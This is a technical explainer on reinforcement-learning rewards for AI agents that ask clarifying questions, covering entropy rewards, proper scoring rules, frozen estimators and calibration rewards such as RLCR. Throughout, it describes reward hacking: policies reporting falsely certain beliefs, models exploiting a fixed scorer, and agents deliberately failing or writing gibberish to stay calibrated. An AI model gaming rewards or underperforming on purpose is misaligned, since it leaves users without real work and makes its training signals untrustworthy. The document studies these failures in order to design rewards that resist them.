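# Rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty about what a user wants: proper scoring rules and frozen belief estimators against gaming

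## Know the failure: an agent paid for its own certainty

A clarifying agent is an AI system that can ask its user a question before acting on a request. This matters because many requests leave out something the agent needs. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book me a flight next week", which doesn't specify a day, departure airport or budget. The agent cannot observe the user's intent, which is what the user actually wants, so it has to ask or act on a guess.

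Language models tend to guess when a request is ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a question about a company's operating loss carryforward when the model's table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A standard model answers without asking which year the user means. Better instructions do not fix this, so designers turn to training. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, one prompt made it ask every time, even when the request was clear. Another prompt let the model decide, and it asked about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones.

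The usual kind of training here is reinforcement learning. The model in training is called the policy, because it serves as a rule for choosing what to say or do next. The policy produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, the policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output gets an advantage:

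advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Most set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The user is normally played by a simulator, a second language model that the designer has told the true intent, so during training the designer usually knows exactly what the agent is trying to find out.

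### Why the final result is a thin signal

The obvious reward, for getting the task right, gives no credit for a good question when the task fails. In what Kong and colleagues call "honorable failures", the agent asks the right question, learns the departure airport, and then botches the booking. It receives zero reward, the same as an agent that never asked. If every conversation in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the good question. When a conversation succeeds, plain GRPO applies one advantage to every word of it, so a pointless question is reinforced as much as a useful one. *A²TGPO* (2026) gives the same reason for scoring single turns: a reward for the whole conversation carries little information about what each turn was worth.

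A final-result reward can still teach an agent to ask good questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a set-up that fixes the number of questions in advance, so the policy cannot skip them, and rewards the policy for how fully the final product satisfies the user's hidden wishes. Each conversation's reward is compared with the mean for a group of conversations about the same request. Details that anyone could guess from the request appear in every conversation, so subtracting the mean cancels the credit for them and leaves mostly credit for better questions. An extra reward is therefore most justified where the agent decides whether to ask, conversations are long and successes are rare.

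The extra reward that many designers choose is payment for becoming less uncertain about the intent. That requires a measure of uncertainty.

### Belief, entropy and information gain

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible intents. Suppose a user types "send Sam the report". The address book holds two Sams and the folder holds two reports, so there are four possible intents. Nothing makes one more likely than another, so the right belief gives each a probability of 0.25.

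Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief that gives probability p(i) to intent i, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

in bits. Four equally likely intents give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The information gain of a question is the fall in entropy that the question and its answer bring, averaged over the possible answers. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, credit this definition to work by Lindley in 1956.

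In the example, "Do you mean the March report?" rules out two of the four intents whichever way the user answers, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. A narrower question, "The March report, to Sam Ortiz?", gains only 0.81 bits on average. A yes leaves no uncertainty, but the answer is no three times in four, which leaves three intents and 1.58 bits. No yes/no question can gain more than 1 bit on average.

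This quantity is hard to compute for real requests. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that it would mean averaging over every goal a user might have and every answer the user might give. Designers therefore use a stand-in, and the trouble starts with their choice of stand-in.

In the simplest design, the policy writes out its belief (a stated belief) and is rewarded for the fall in that belief's entropy. A policy can then ask nothing and report 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01. The entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, so the policy earns about 1.76 bits. That is more than any honest yes/no question can earn on average, and the policy gets it a turn sooner.

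GRPO would immediately favor the collapsed report. If three outputs in a group of four ask the good question and get a reward of 1 each, while the fourth makes the collapsed report and gets 1.76, the mean reward is 1.19 and the sample standard deviation is 0.38. Each good question then gets an advantage of −0.5 and the collapsed report gets +1.5, so training makes the good question rarer.

This is belief collapse, in which a belief becomes nearly certain without evidence to justify it. Under Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, an agent's belief after an answer must equal, on average, its belief before the answer. Without an answer, there is no reason for the belief to change. The entropy formula enforces neither condition. It uses only two lists of probabilities, so it would give the same result if the policy had put its 0.97 on any other intent, even though the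 favoured intent is right only a quarter of the time.

Designers have used rewards of this general form. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), for instance, gives an agent the game's ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to the fall in entropy of the agent's own beliefs about the game's hidden features.

### Language models paid for certainty

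The best evidence of what happens under such a reward comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers have tried to train language models without answer keys by rewarding them for confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, INTUITOR. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. INTUITOR's reward, self-certainty, is the average distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's own distribution at each step. The reward rises as the model's predictions become more peaked, whether or not they are correct.

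Rewarding a model for its own certainty works surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on MATH, a set of competition problems, and its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO with the correct answers reached 63.6%. But when they dropped the group comparison and maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose for a while before training collapsed. Rewarding low entropy had an even worse result: after a few updates, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated one character whatever the prompt.

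Zhao and colleagues concluded that GRPO's group comparison protects against this, since it uses self-certainty only to rank outputs against each other. Later runs suggest that the protection is weak. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained several models with INTUITOR in its GRPO form and in October 2026 reported this for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training step | Mean self-certainty | Accuracy on MATH |
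| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 55.03 | 73.43% |
| 80 | 61.54 | 0% |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, also fell to zero while its self-certainty rose. In one example of the decline, the problem required the proper divisors of 284. The final INTUITOR checkpoint computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list, checked the list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer. Its self-certainty on that response was 101.60, against 93.74 for an earlier checkpoint's correct response.

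Lu and colleagues also tried some simple fixes, with one run each. Discarding 40% of the responses at random slowed the fall in accuracy, but it still ended at 15%. Replacing the continuous reward with a reward of 1 for the two most certain responses in each group raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but final accuracy was 6.1%. Both versions still rewarded certainty rather than correctness.

Why should accuracy rise first? Lu and colleagues offer a small model of the process. A policy chooses among three branches, only one of them correct:

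| Branch | Starting probability | Certainty bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.80 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.19 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 2 |

Training multiplies each branch's probability by e^(bonus × θ), where θ grows as training goes on, and then rescales the three to sum to 1. Early on, the correct branch gains at the expense of the hesitant one, and its probability climbs from 0.19 to about 0.52. The confident error starts with a tiny probability but grows at a faster rate, so it eventually overtakes the correct branch, and the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero. Expected self-certainty keeps rising throughout this decline. The same reward causes both the early gain and the later collapse, because it depends on certainty, and raising certainty improves correctness only at first.

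Other experiments show the same pattern. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-certainty with two entropy-based rewards and found that accuracy improved for roughly 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below that of the untrained model. A mathematics-specialised Qwen model was an exception and kept improving. A model can also raise its certainty easily by giving shorter answers. On programming tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that four different certainty rewards all cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100. Responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens under a reward based on running the code against tests.

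He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as sharpening, in which these rewards amplify whatever the model already favoured. This helps when the model's initial confidence goes with correctness and hurts otherwise. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoids the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that this is because, with more problems, the answer to each one sharpens more slowly, while a drift common to all of them grows at the same rate and can eventually dominate.

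All of these are reasoning tasks without a user whose intent is hidden, and the certainty involved is about the next token rather than about what a user wants. So the experiments do not measure how fast a clarifying agent would collapse. They do show that ordinary training can raise certainty without making answers correct, even when it has to do so fairly indirectly. A policy that writes its own belief can raise its certainty much more directly, by writing different numbers. Sharpening would also help such a policy less, because the request in the four-intent example favours no intent over another, which leaves no correct initial leaning to amplify.

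### Anchoring and freezing

One of two separate defences is a truth-anchored reward, which depends on the probability that the belief gives to the true intent (or the correct answer). Certainty about the wrong thing is then no longer rewarded, and the 0.97 report would score badly three times in four. By contrast, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes certainty rewards as having no anchor in a target answer, an outcome in the environment or a human-grounded evaluator.

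The other defence is to measure belief with a frozen estimator, a model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. A moving estimator uses the policy's own probabilities, which shift with every update, so the policy can raise its reward by adjusting its own confidence. A frozen estimator prevents this by computing the probabilities from the conversation with its fixed weights.

Designers can use either defence without the other, and all four combinations exist:

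| | Moving estimator | Frozen estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No anchor** | INTUITOR as normally run (Zhao and colleagues) | INTUITOR with a fixed scorer (Zhao and colleagues) |
| **Anchored to the truth** | Deng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |

Deng and colleagues use the model they are training to measure how much the log-probability of the true goal rises after a question and its answer, and they reward that rise. Li and colleagues use a fixed model to compare the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply.

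The top right cell is the most instructive because it shows that freezing the scorer is not enough. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing self-certainty with the unchanged starting model. Around step 100, the policy learned to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer. Responses grew sharply longer and accuracy collapsed, while the moving scorer stayed stable in the same test. A fixed scorer with no anchor is still open to gaming because the policy writes the text being scored, and the scorer does not change as the policy learns to exploit it.

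Anchoring has limits too. A policy can still ask leading questions, and anchoring requires knowing the user's true intent. The designer knows it when the user is simulated, but real users' requests aren't labeled with it.

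## Score the stated belief against the true intent

Even when the reward depends on the true intent, the designer must still choose a formula, and the most obvious one, the linear score, fails. It sets the reward equal to the probability that the policy's stated belief gave the true intent, so a probability of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.25. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5 for one intent, 0.3 for another and 0.1 for each of two more. A policy that reports those numbers gets 0.36 on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If it instead reports certainty in the most likely intent, it gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The linear score therefore still rewards belief collapse.

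A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can also amount to the linear score. If a policy picks one option at random according to its own probabilities, its average reward is exactly the probability it gave to the right option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which trains models to put probabilities on a fixed list of options, predicts that this reward will produce overconfidence. It also describes a fix from an open-source project, which subtracts from the reward the probability the policy gave to its pick. On average, the resulting updates point in the same direction as those of the Brier score, one of the two honest scores derived below, but are half the size.

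Scoring beliefs stated as sets can have the same flaw. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that lifts cups to find a hidden object and writes down which cups remain possible. Suppose cups 2 and 4 are left, and a judge who can see the object grades the share of the agent's claims that are true. The correct statement "cups 2, 4" gets 1/2. The statement "cup 4" gets 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so the score doesn't penalize an unsupported guess on average. Sin and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the agent with the exact probabilities, which their simulator can compute.

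### Proper and strictly proper scores

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition of a score that removes the incentive to exaggerate. Write p for the warranted belief, meaning the probabilities that the conversation so far supports, and b for the belief that the policy states. A scoring rule S(b, i) gives the reward for stating b when intent i turns out to be the true one. The expected reward is

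S(b; p) = Σ p(i) S(b, i)

The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(b; p) for every p and b, so no other report scores higher on average than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when b = p.

The zero-one score gives 1 if the intent with the highest stated probability is the true one, and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper. If the warranted belief is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, an agent that reports 0.97 for the most likely intent gets the same score as one that reports honestly, because both rank the same intent first. A designer who wants to discourage collapse needs a strictly proper rule.

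There are many of these, and a result due to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 describes them all. Take any convex function G of the belief, meaning a bowl-shaped surface over the possible beliefs, with slope G′. Then

S(b, i) = G(b) − Σⱼ G′ⱼ(b) b(j) + G′ᵢ(b)

is a proper score, and apart from some technical exceptions every proper score has this form. Averaging over the true intent shows why it works:

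S(b; p) = G(b) + Σⱼ G′ⱼ(b) (p(j) − b(j))

The right-hand side is the height, at p, of the flat surface that touches the bowl at b. The bowl never dips below this surface, so the right-hand side is at most G(p), which is what the honest report earns. If the bowl has no flat stretches, the surface touches it only at b, and every dishonest report earns strictly less. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules came to be used systematically to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

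### Why collapse now costs and evidence pays

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true intent, S(b, i) = log₂ b(i). It is 0 for certainty in the truth and negative otherwise. Its expected value splits into two parts:

Σ p(i) log₂ b(i) = Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) − Σ p(i) log₂ (p(i) / b(i)) = −H(p) − KL(p‖b)

H(p) is the entropy of the warranted belief. KL(p‖b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the report departs from that belief. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when b = p.

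H(p) depends on the evidence in the conversation, so the policy can lower it only by getting more evidence. KL(p‖b) also depends on the reported belief b. If a policy reports 0.97 without asking anything, it changes b but not p, so H(p) stays the same, KL(p‖b) grows, and the expected reward falls. The entropy reward had no such penalty for a gap between b and p.

The Brier score sums squared errors. As a loss, where lower is better, it is Σⱼ (b(j) − 1[j = i])², where 1[j = i] is 1 for the true intent and 0 for the others. Its expected value splits in the same way:

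expected Brier loss = Σⱼ p(j)(1 − p(j)) + Σⱼ (b(j) − p(j))²

The first sum measures the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, and the second is the squared distance between report and warranted belief.

Here are both scores for the example of two Sams and two reports, before and after the agent asks which report the user means.

| Evidence | Stated belief | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier loss |
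| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request only | 0.25 for each intent | −2 | 0.75 |
| Request only | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −4.99 | 1.44 |
| Request and one answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

Collapsing, which earned the entropy reward, loses 2.99 bits here, all of it from divergence. Asking the question and reporting honestly is now the best of the three options.

These are averages, and the collapsed report is right a quarter of the time. When it is right, it scores −0.04, far better than the honest report's −2. A truth-anchored score from a single conversation can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, so the policy has to be scored on conversations with many users before the penalties for overconfidence outweigh the gains from lucky guesses.

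### How the score pays for information

An honest policy's expected log score is −H(p) before a question. Afterwards it is −H(p_a), where p_a is the warranted belief given answer a. Averaged over the answers, the improvement is

H(p) − Σ P(a) H(p_a)

which is the information gain of the question. The designer therefore doesn't have to calculate information gain, since scoring honest beliefs against the true intent pays it on average. In the example, the rise from −2 to −1 is the question's 1 bit of gain.

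Lindley meant the measure for experiments run to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. DeGroot's 1962 generalisation covers every proper score. It replaces −H with the convex function G that generates the score, so the expected improvement is the average of G over the possible later beliefs, minus G of the present belief. This difference is never negative, because G is convex and honest later beliefs average to the present one. For the Brier score, the gain is the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities.

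The two measures are equal only on average, and scoring against the true intent has a further advantage in single conversations. Suppose this user nearly always wants the March report sent to Sam Ortiz, so the warranted belief is 0.85 for that intent and 0.05 for each of the other three. The agent asks whether the user wants that, and the user says no. The three remaining intents are equally likely, so entropy has risen from 0.85 bits to 1.58. An entropy reward would penalize the agent 0.74 bits for discovering that its best guess was wrong. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* points out that observed information, defined this way, can be negative. But the log score of the true intent rises from −4.32 to −1.58, so the agent gains 2.74 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, each measure gives a gain of 0.61 bits.

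Deng and colleagues, who reward the rise in the log-probability of the true goal, use Bayes' rule to write that rise in another form:

log [ P(answer | true goal, question) / P(answer | question) ]

The agent gets a large reward for an answer that a user with the true goal would probably give but users in general probably would not. It gets no reward for an answer that every user would give regardless of their goal.

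Not every measure of how far a belief moves has these properties. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never carries negative information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries none, and the order in which news arrives doesn't change the total information on average. Each valid measure corresponds to one measure of uncertainty: divergence to entropy, and squared distance to Σ p(1 − p), the uncertainty term in the Brier decomposition. The unsquared distance between the beliefs before and after the news is not valid.

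Viteri and colleagues give an example in which an invalid measure gives the higher reward to the wrong action. There are sixteen equally likely possibilities, or four unknown bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities, revealing everything at once earns 1.875, while each of the three single steps earns 1, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers to learn less. Information gain (4 bits against 3) and Brier gain (0.94 against 0.44) are both higher when the agent learns everything.

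### Choosing between log and Brier

A designer choosing between the log score and the Brier loss has to consider how severe the worst penalty should be. The log score has no lower limit. It is minus infinity if the policy gives the true intent a probability of 0, and about −20 if the probability is one in a million. The Brier loss never exceeds 2.

One extreme score can hide the differences between the other outputs in a training group. Suppose that in a GRPO group of four, one output asks the good question and scores −1, while the others ask nothing and score −2. The good output gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5, a difference of 2. If one of those others scores −20 instead, the good output's advantage becomes 0.57 and that of the two outputs still at −2 becomes 0.46, a difference of only 0.11. The model still learns to avoid the extreme report, but it learns almost nothing about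 asking the question. A bounded score also matters when the designer adds a reward for completing the task. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows this for confidence in a model's own answers.

The log score's severity is useful, though, because it separates a probability of 0.01 for the true intent from one of 0.0001 by 6.6 bits, while the Brier loss changes by at most about 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery connect this to decisions in which an agent acts only if its probability for some yes/no matter exceeds a threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the log score gives increasing weight to thresholds as they approach 0 or 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly derives a Brier-type reward by averaging a reward evenly over all risk thresholds, and a log-type one by using a different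 weighting. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 matters for an agent that may delete files, which favours the log score.

The log score is also better suited to a long list of intents. With 100 equally likely intents, a question that splits them in half gains 1 bit, while "Is it number 37?" gains 0.08 bits. Under the Brier score, both gain exactly 0.01. When the intents are equally likely and users answer truthfully, the Brier gain of any yes/no question is 1 divided by the number of intents, however the question splits them. In the example of the Sams, asking only about the report and asking "The March report, to Sam Ortiz?" both have a Brier gain of 0.25, although their information gains differ by 0.19 bits. Splitting the list in half does lead to larger Brier gains later, because each question gains more when the list is shorter, but a reward based only on the next question's gain doesn't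 favour it.

The log score also requires less information, because it depends only on the probability of the true intent. Gneiting and Raftery report Bernardo's proof that, for forecasts of continuous quantities and under mild conditions, only logarithmic scores are proper and have this property. The Brier loss also depends on how the policy distributes the remaining probability among the other intents. For example, a belief that gives 0.5 to the true intent and 0.5 to one rival has a loss of 0.5, while a belief that gives the true intent only 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over three rivals has a lower loss of 0.40.

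The Brier score therefore suits short lists of intents and noisy training, while the log score suits long lists and cases where rare intents matter. The log score is minus infinity when the true intent was given zero probability, so anyone who uses it has to handle that case.

### How clipping and rescaling bring collapse back

The usual remedy is to clip the score, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes a clipped log reward in other recent work. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which scores a model's confidence in a single answer, builds a small constant ε into the logarithm. Every confidence below ε then earns the same reward, as does every confidence above 1 − ε, so the model cannot learn to distinguish between values within either range. With only two outcomes, clipping has no other drawback, and the rule remains proper,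 though not strictly proper.

Clipping does more damage when there are many intents. Suppose the score is log₂ of b(i) or of 0.01, whichever probability is larger, and the evidence supports 0.5 for one of 100 intents and about 0.005 for each of the other 99. An honest report has an expected score of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−6.64) = −3.82. A report of 1 for the favourite and 0 for everything else has an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6.64) = −3.32. Because 0 and 0.005 get the same clipped score, the policy can move probability from all 99 unlikely intents to the favourite without scoring lower when one of the 99 is correct. The clipped rule is therefore improper, since collapsing the belief onto one intent raises the expected score by half a bit.

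Putting the floor on the report is safer. The designer can require the report to give every listed intent a probability of at least ε, with the probabilities still summing to 1, and apply the ordinary log score. If the warranted belief puts every intent above the floor, reporting that belief is still the only best choice. The floor has to be small, at most 1 divided by the number of intents.

Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this is generally true of the skill scores used in meteorology, which rescale a forecaster's average score against a reference forecast. GRPO also rescales scores, dividing them by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the evidence supports 0.6 for one intent and 0.4 for another. Three outputs in a group report this honestly, and a fourth reports 0.99 for the favourite. Before rescaling, the honest report has an expected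 log score (base 2) of −0.97 and the overconfident one −2.67, so the overconfident report should be rewarded less.

But every output in the group is scored against the same true intent. When the favourite is true, the overconfident output beats the other three, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.5. When the favourite is false, it gets −1.5. In a group of four where the other three outputs score the same, these are the odd output's only possible nonzero advantages, however large the gap in scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore makes the heavy penalty for a confident error the same size as the small reward for a lucky guess. The average advantage is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = +0.3, so training reinforces overconfidence even though the score is strictly proper. If the designer subtracts the group mean but skips the division, the average advantage is −1.27, and the incentive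 remains proper.

### When intents are free text

So far the policy has assigned a probability to each intent on a list. But real intents are sentences, and nobody can list them all. Damani and colleagues say that enumerating and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when the answer space is large, and their models state just one answer with one confidence. A designer who wants a full probability distribution over intents has several options, each with a drawback.

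With a **fixed option list**, the designer lists the possible intents, including the true one, and the policy assigns their probabilities. The scores above then apply exactly. However, the list shows the policy which readings of the request are possible, and working those out is part of a clarifying agent's task. The policy also gets no practice with intents the designer did not think of.

Policies usually write round numbers, which adds little to the penalty under the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that, with a fixed set of confidence values, a version of the Brier score is best when the model puts all its weight on the value closest to the true probability. Under the log score, however, rounding to 0 risks an infinite penalty. If the permitted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a policy that believes 0.02 should therefore write 0.1.

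In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several candidate answers, each with a confidence. For one medical case, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. When only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to at most 1, and any remainder covers unlisted answers. They tested the model on questions after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Its lists scored 0.27 for correct answers and 1.00 for distinctness, compared with 0.22 and 0.62 for lists made by repeatedly sampling a model trained to give one answer.

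Puri and colleagues calculate a calibration loss by averaging (confidence − correctness)² over the candidates. If a policy were scored on this alone, it could get a perfect loss of 0 by listing absurd candidates with a confidence of 0, since all of them would be wrong. They also reward every correct candidate, which removes this incentive.

If an explicit "other" option is scored like the rest, the policy can list nonsense, put all its probability on "other" and be right every time. One fix is to treat the probability of "other" as spread evenly over a large number M of unlisted intents. If the true intent is unlisted, the policy then scores log₂(b(other) / M). With M = 1,000, putting everything on "other" scores about −10 bits, so the policy does better to name likely intents. The designer has to choose M and still needs a way to decide whether a candidate means the same as the true intent.

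**The likelihood of a written goal.** The designer writes the true intent as a sentence, and a language model computes the probability of that sentence, token by token, given the conversation. Deng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use rewards of this kind. The reward is a log score on text. A log score requires only the probability of the true intent, so the designer doesn't need a list of possible intents. The policy states no belief, so it has no numbers to inflate.

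The cost is that the score mixes meaning with wording. If the sentence expresses only one intent, then

log P(sentence) = log P(intent) + log P(sentence | intent)

"Send Sam Ortiz the March report" and "Email the March figures to Sam Ortiz" express the same intent, but each has its own probability. If the agent asks a question that gets the user to repeat the designer's phrasing, that phrasing becomes more probable and the agent earns a reward, even if it already knew what the user wanted. Because the reward is a single number, it doesn't separate information gained about the intent from a better match to the phrasing.

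**Textual scoring rules.** The policy can also describe its belief in prose, such as "They want the March report, but I can't tell which Sam." A language model often grades such text by comparing it with the truth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, point out that these judgements are not proper and may encourage guessing or irrelevant additions. In their alternative, which builds on earlier work by Wu and Hartline, a language model first summarises reference texts into a list of points, such as "the user wants the March report". In a second step, a language model reads the policy's text and marks each point as agree, disagree or no information. A numerical score then compares the marks with the truth.

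The score for a single point is proper if it meets two conditions. A correct statement must score at least as high as any other mark. When the writer knows only how often the point is true in general, "no information" must score at least as high on average as a guess. One such rule gives 1/2 for "no information" and, for a point that is true half the time, 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. A blind guess then also averages 1/2, so the rule is proper but does not penalise guessing. A designer worried about collapse should give "no information" a slightly higher score.

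The guarantee holds only if the language model reading the policy's text reverses its meaning less than half the time and reads the true text perfectly. A badly chosen list of points does not break properness. Lu, Wu and colleagues tested the method on peer reviews of homework in two university algorithms classes, choosing the proper score that best matched the instructors' grades. Its correlation with those grades was 0.717, against 0.294 for the best earlier version, so a proper score for text can still track human grading. The test did not include a policy trained to exploit the language model.

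These rules discard degrees of belief, since the policy can only agree, disagree or abstain. They also score each point separately, which hides connections between points. Suppose the user wants either the March report for Sam Ortiz or the June report for the other Sam, with equal probability. Asking which report the user wants would also settle which Sam it is for. A point-by-point score would count two open questions, although there is only 1 bit of uncertainty.

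### Honest reports still need evidence

Under a strictly proper score, an agent maximises its expected score by honestly reporting its current belief. An agent that never asks anything and always reports 0.25 for each of the four intents is honest. Its expected score of −2 beats that of the collapsed report, but it will never improve. Gneiting and Raftery, following earlier work by Gneiting and others, describe the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness, or how concentrated the belief is, subject to calibration. The silent agent is calibrated, because each intent is the true one a quarter of the time, but its belief has no sharpness. A good question raises the expected score, but whether the agent asks it depends on when the designer takes the score and how heavily asking is penalised.

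The policy can also sharpen its stated belief without asking, by learning the habits of the simulated users it trains on. If they want the March report 80% of the time, a policy that assigns March a probability of 0.8 scores 0.28 bits higher on average than one that assigns 0.5. That belief is honest and correct for those users, but it would be overconfident for real users who want the two reports equally often. The overconfidence would never show up in the training score, because the score is computed from the simulated users' intents.

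## Add the belief score to the task reward without paying for failure

A belief score rewards an agent only for knowing what the user wants, so designers normally add it to a reward for completing the task. Whether the combined reward is safe depends on what the agent is assigning a probability to. In the last section, the agent was scored on its beliefs about the user's intent. In many designs, it instead states the probability that its own answer or action is right, such as a 70% chance that the user wanted the flight it booked. The agent has a lot of influence over whether its action is right. It can deliberately book the wrong flight, report 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated.

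### Why failing on purpose can pay

Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds. Under a strictly proper score, the agent does best by reporting p, so assume it reports honestly. The agent can always lower p, so we still need to determine which p earns the most reward.

Take the Brier score first, as a reward of −(1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. Its expected value is

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

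With the Brier score as its only reward, an agent with a 0.3 chance of success earns −0.21 on average by trying, while an agent that is certain to fail earns 0. An agent that is certain to succeed also earns 0, so the Brier score alone gives no reason to prefer success to failure.

Now add a reward of 1 for success. The total becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p all the way from 0 to 1, so trying always pays. With a natural-log score in place of the Brier score, the total is

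p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the success-or-failure outcome, measured with natural logarithms. This total is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, so an agent whose chance of success is below 0.65 does better by failing for certain.

| Chance of success | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
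| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The base of the logarithm changes the size of the score relative to the task reward. Base 2, which the last section used, makes the score 1.44 times as large as the natural logarithm does and raises the break-even point to about 0.77.

The agent can also fail only some of the time. Chee Heng Tan and colleagues call the general strategy confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026). An agent that could succeed 60% of the time can lower its success rate to 20% by answering properly a third of the time and writing gibberish otherwise, then report a confidence of 0.2. If honest reporting earns more at some lower probability of success, the agent can increase its reward by deliberately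 failing often enough to reach that probability.

### RLCR: correctness minus a Brier penalty

The p² reward is the basis of RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

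where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward runs from 1 for a fully confident right answer to −1 for a fully confident wrong one.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, this reward is highest in expectation when q equals the probability that the answer is right. They also prove that when q is set this way for every answer, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

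They also work out which other scores would do. Write the reward as λ × 1[correct] − S(q, outcome), where λ is the value of a right answer and S is a proper score in its loss form. The correctness incentive holds exactly when

S(p, right) − S(p, wrong) ≤ λ for every p

When confidence p is low, a proper score penalizes a right answer more than a wrong one because the right answer was less expected. The condition requires the task reward to cover that difference. The difference is 1 − 2p for the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. It is ln((1 − p)/p) for the log score, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

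A larger λ still helps a lot in practice. With λ = 5, the break-even point for the natural-log score falls from 0.65 to about 0.02, so the agent gains from deliberate failure only on tasks it would almost never complete.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would face real uncertainty. They tested it on questions with both paragraphs and on six other datasets. The expected calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

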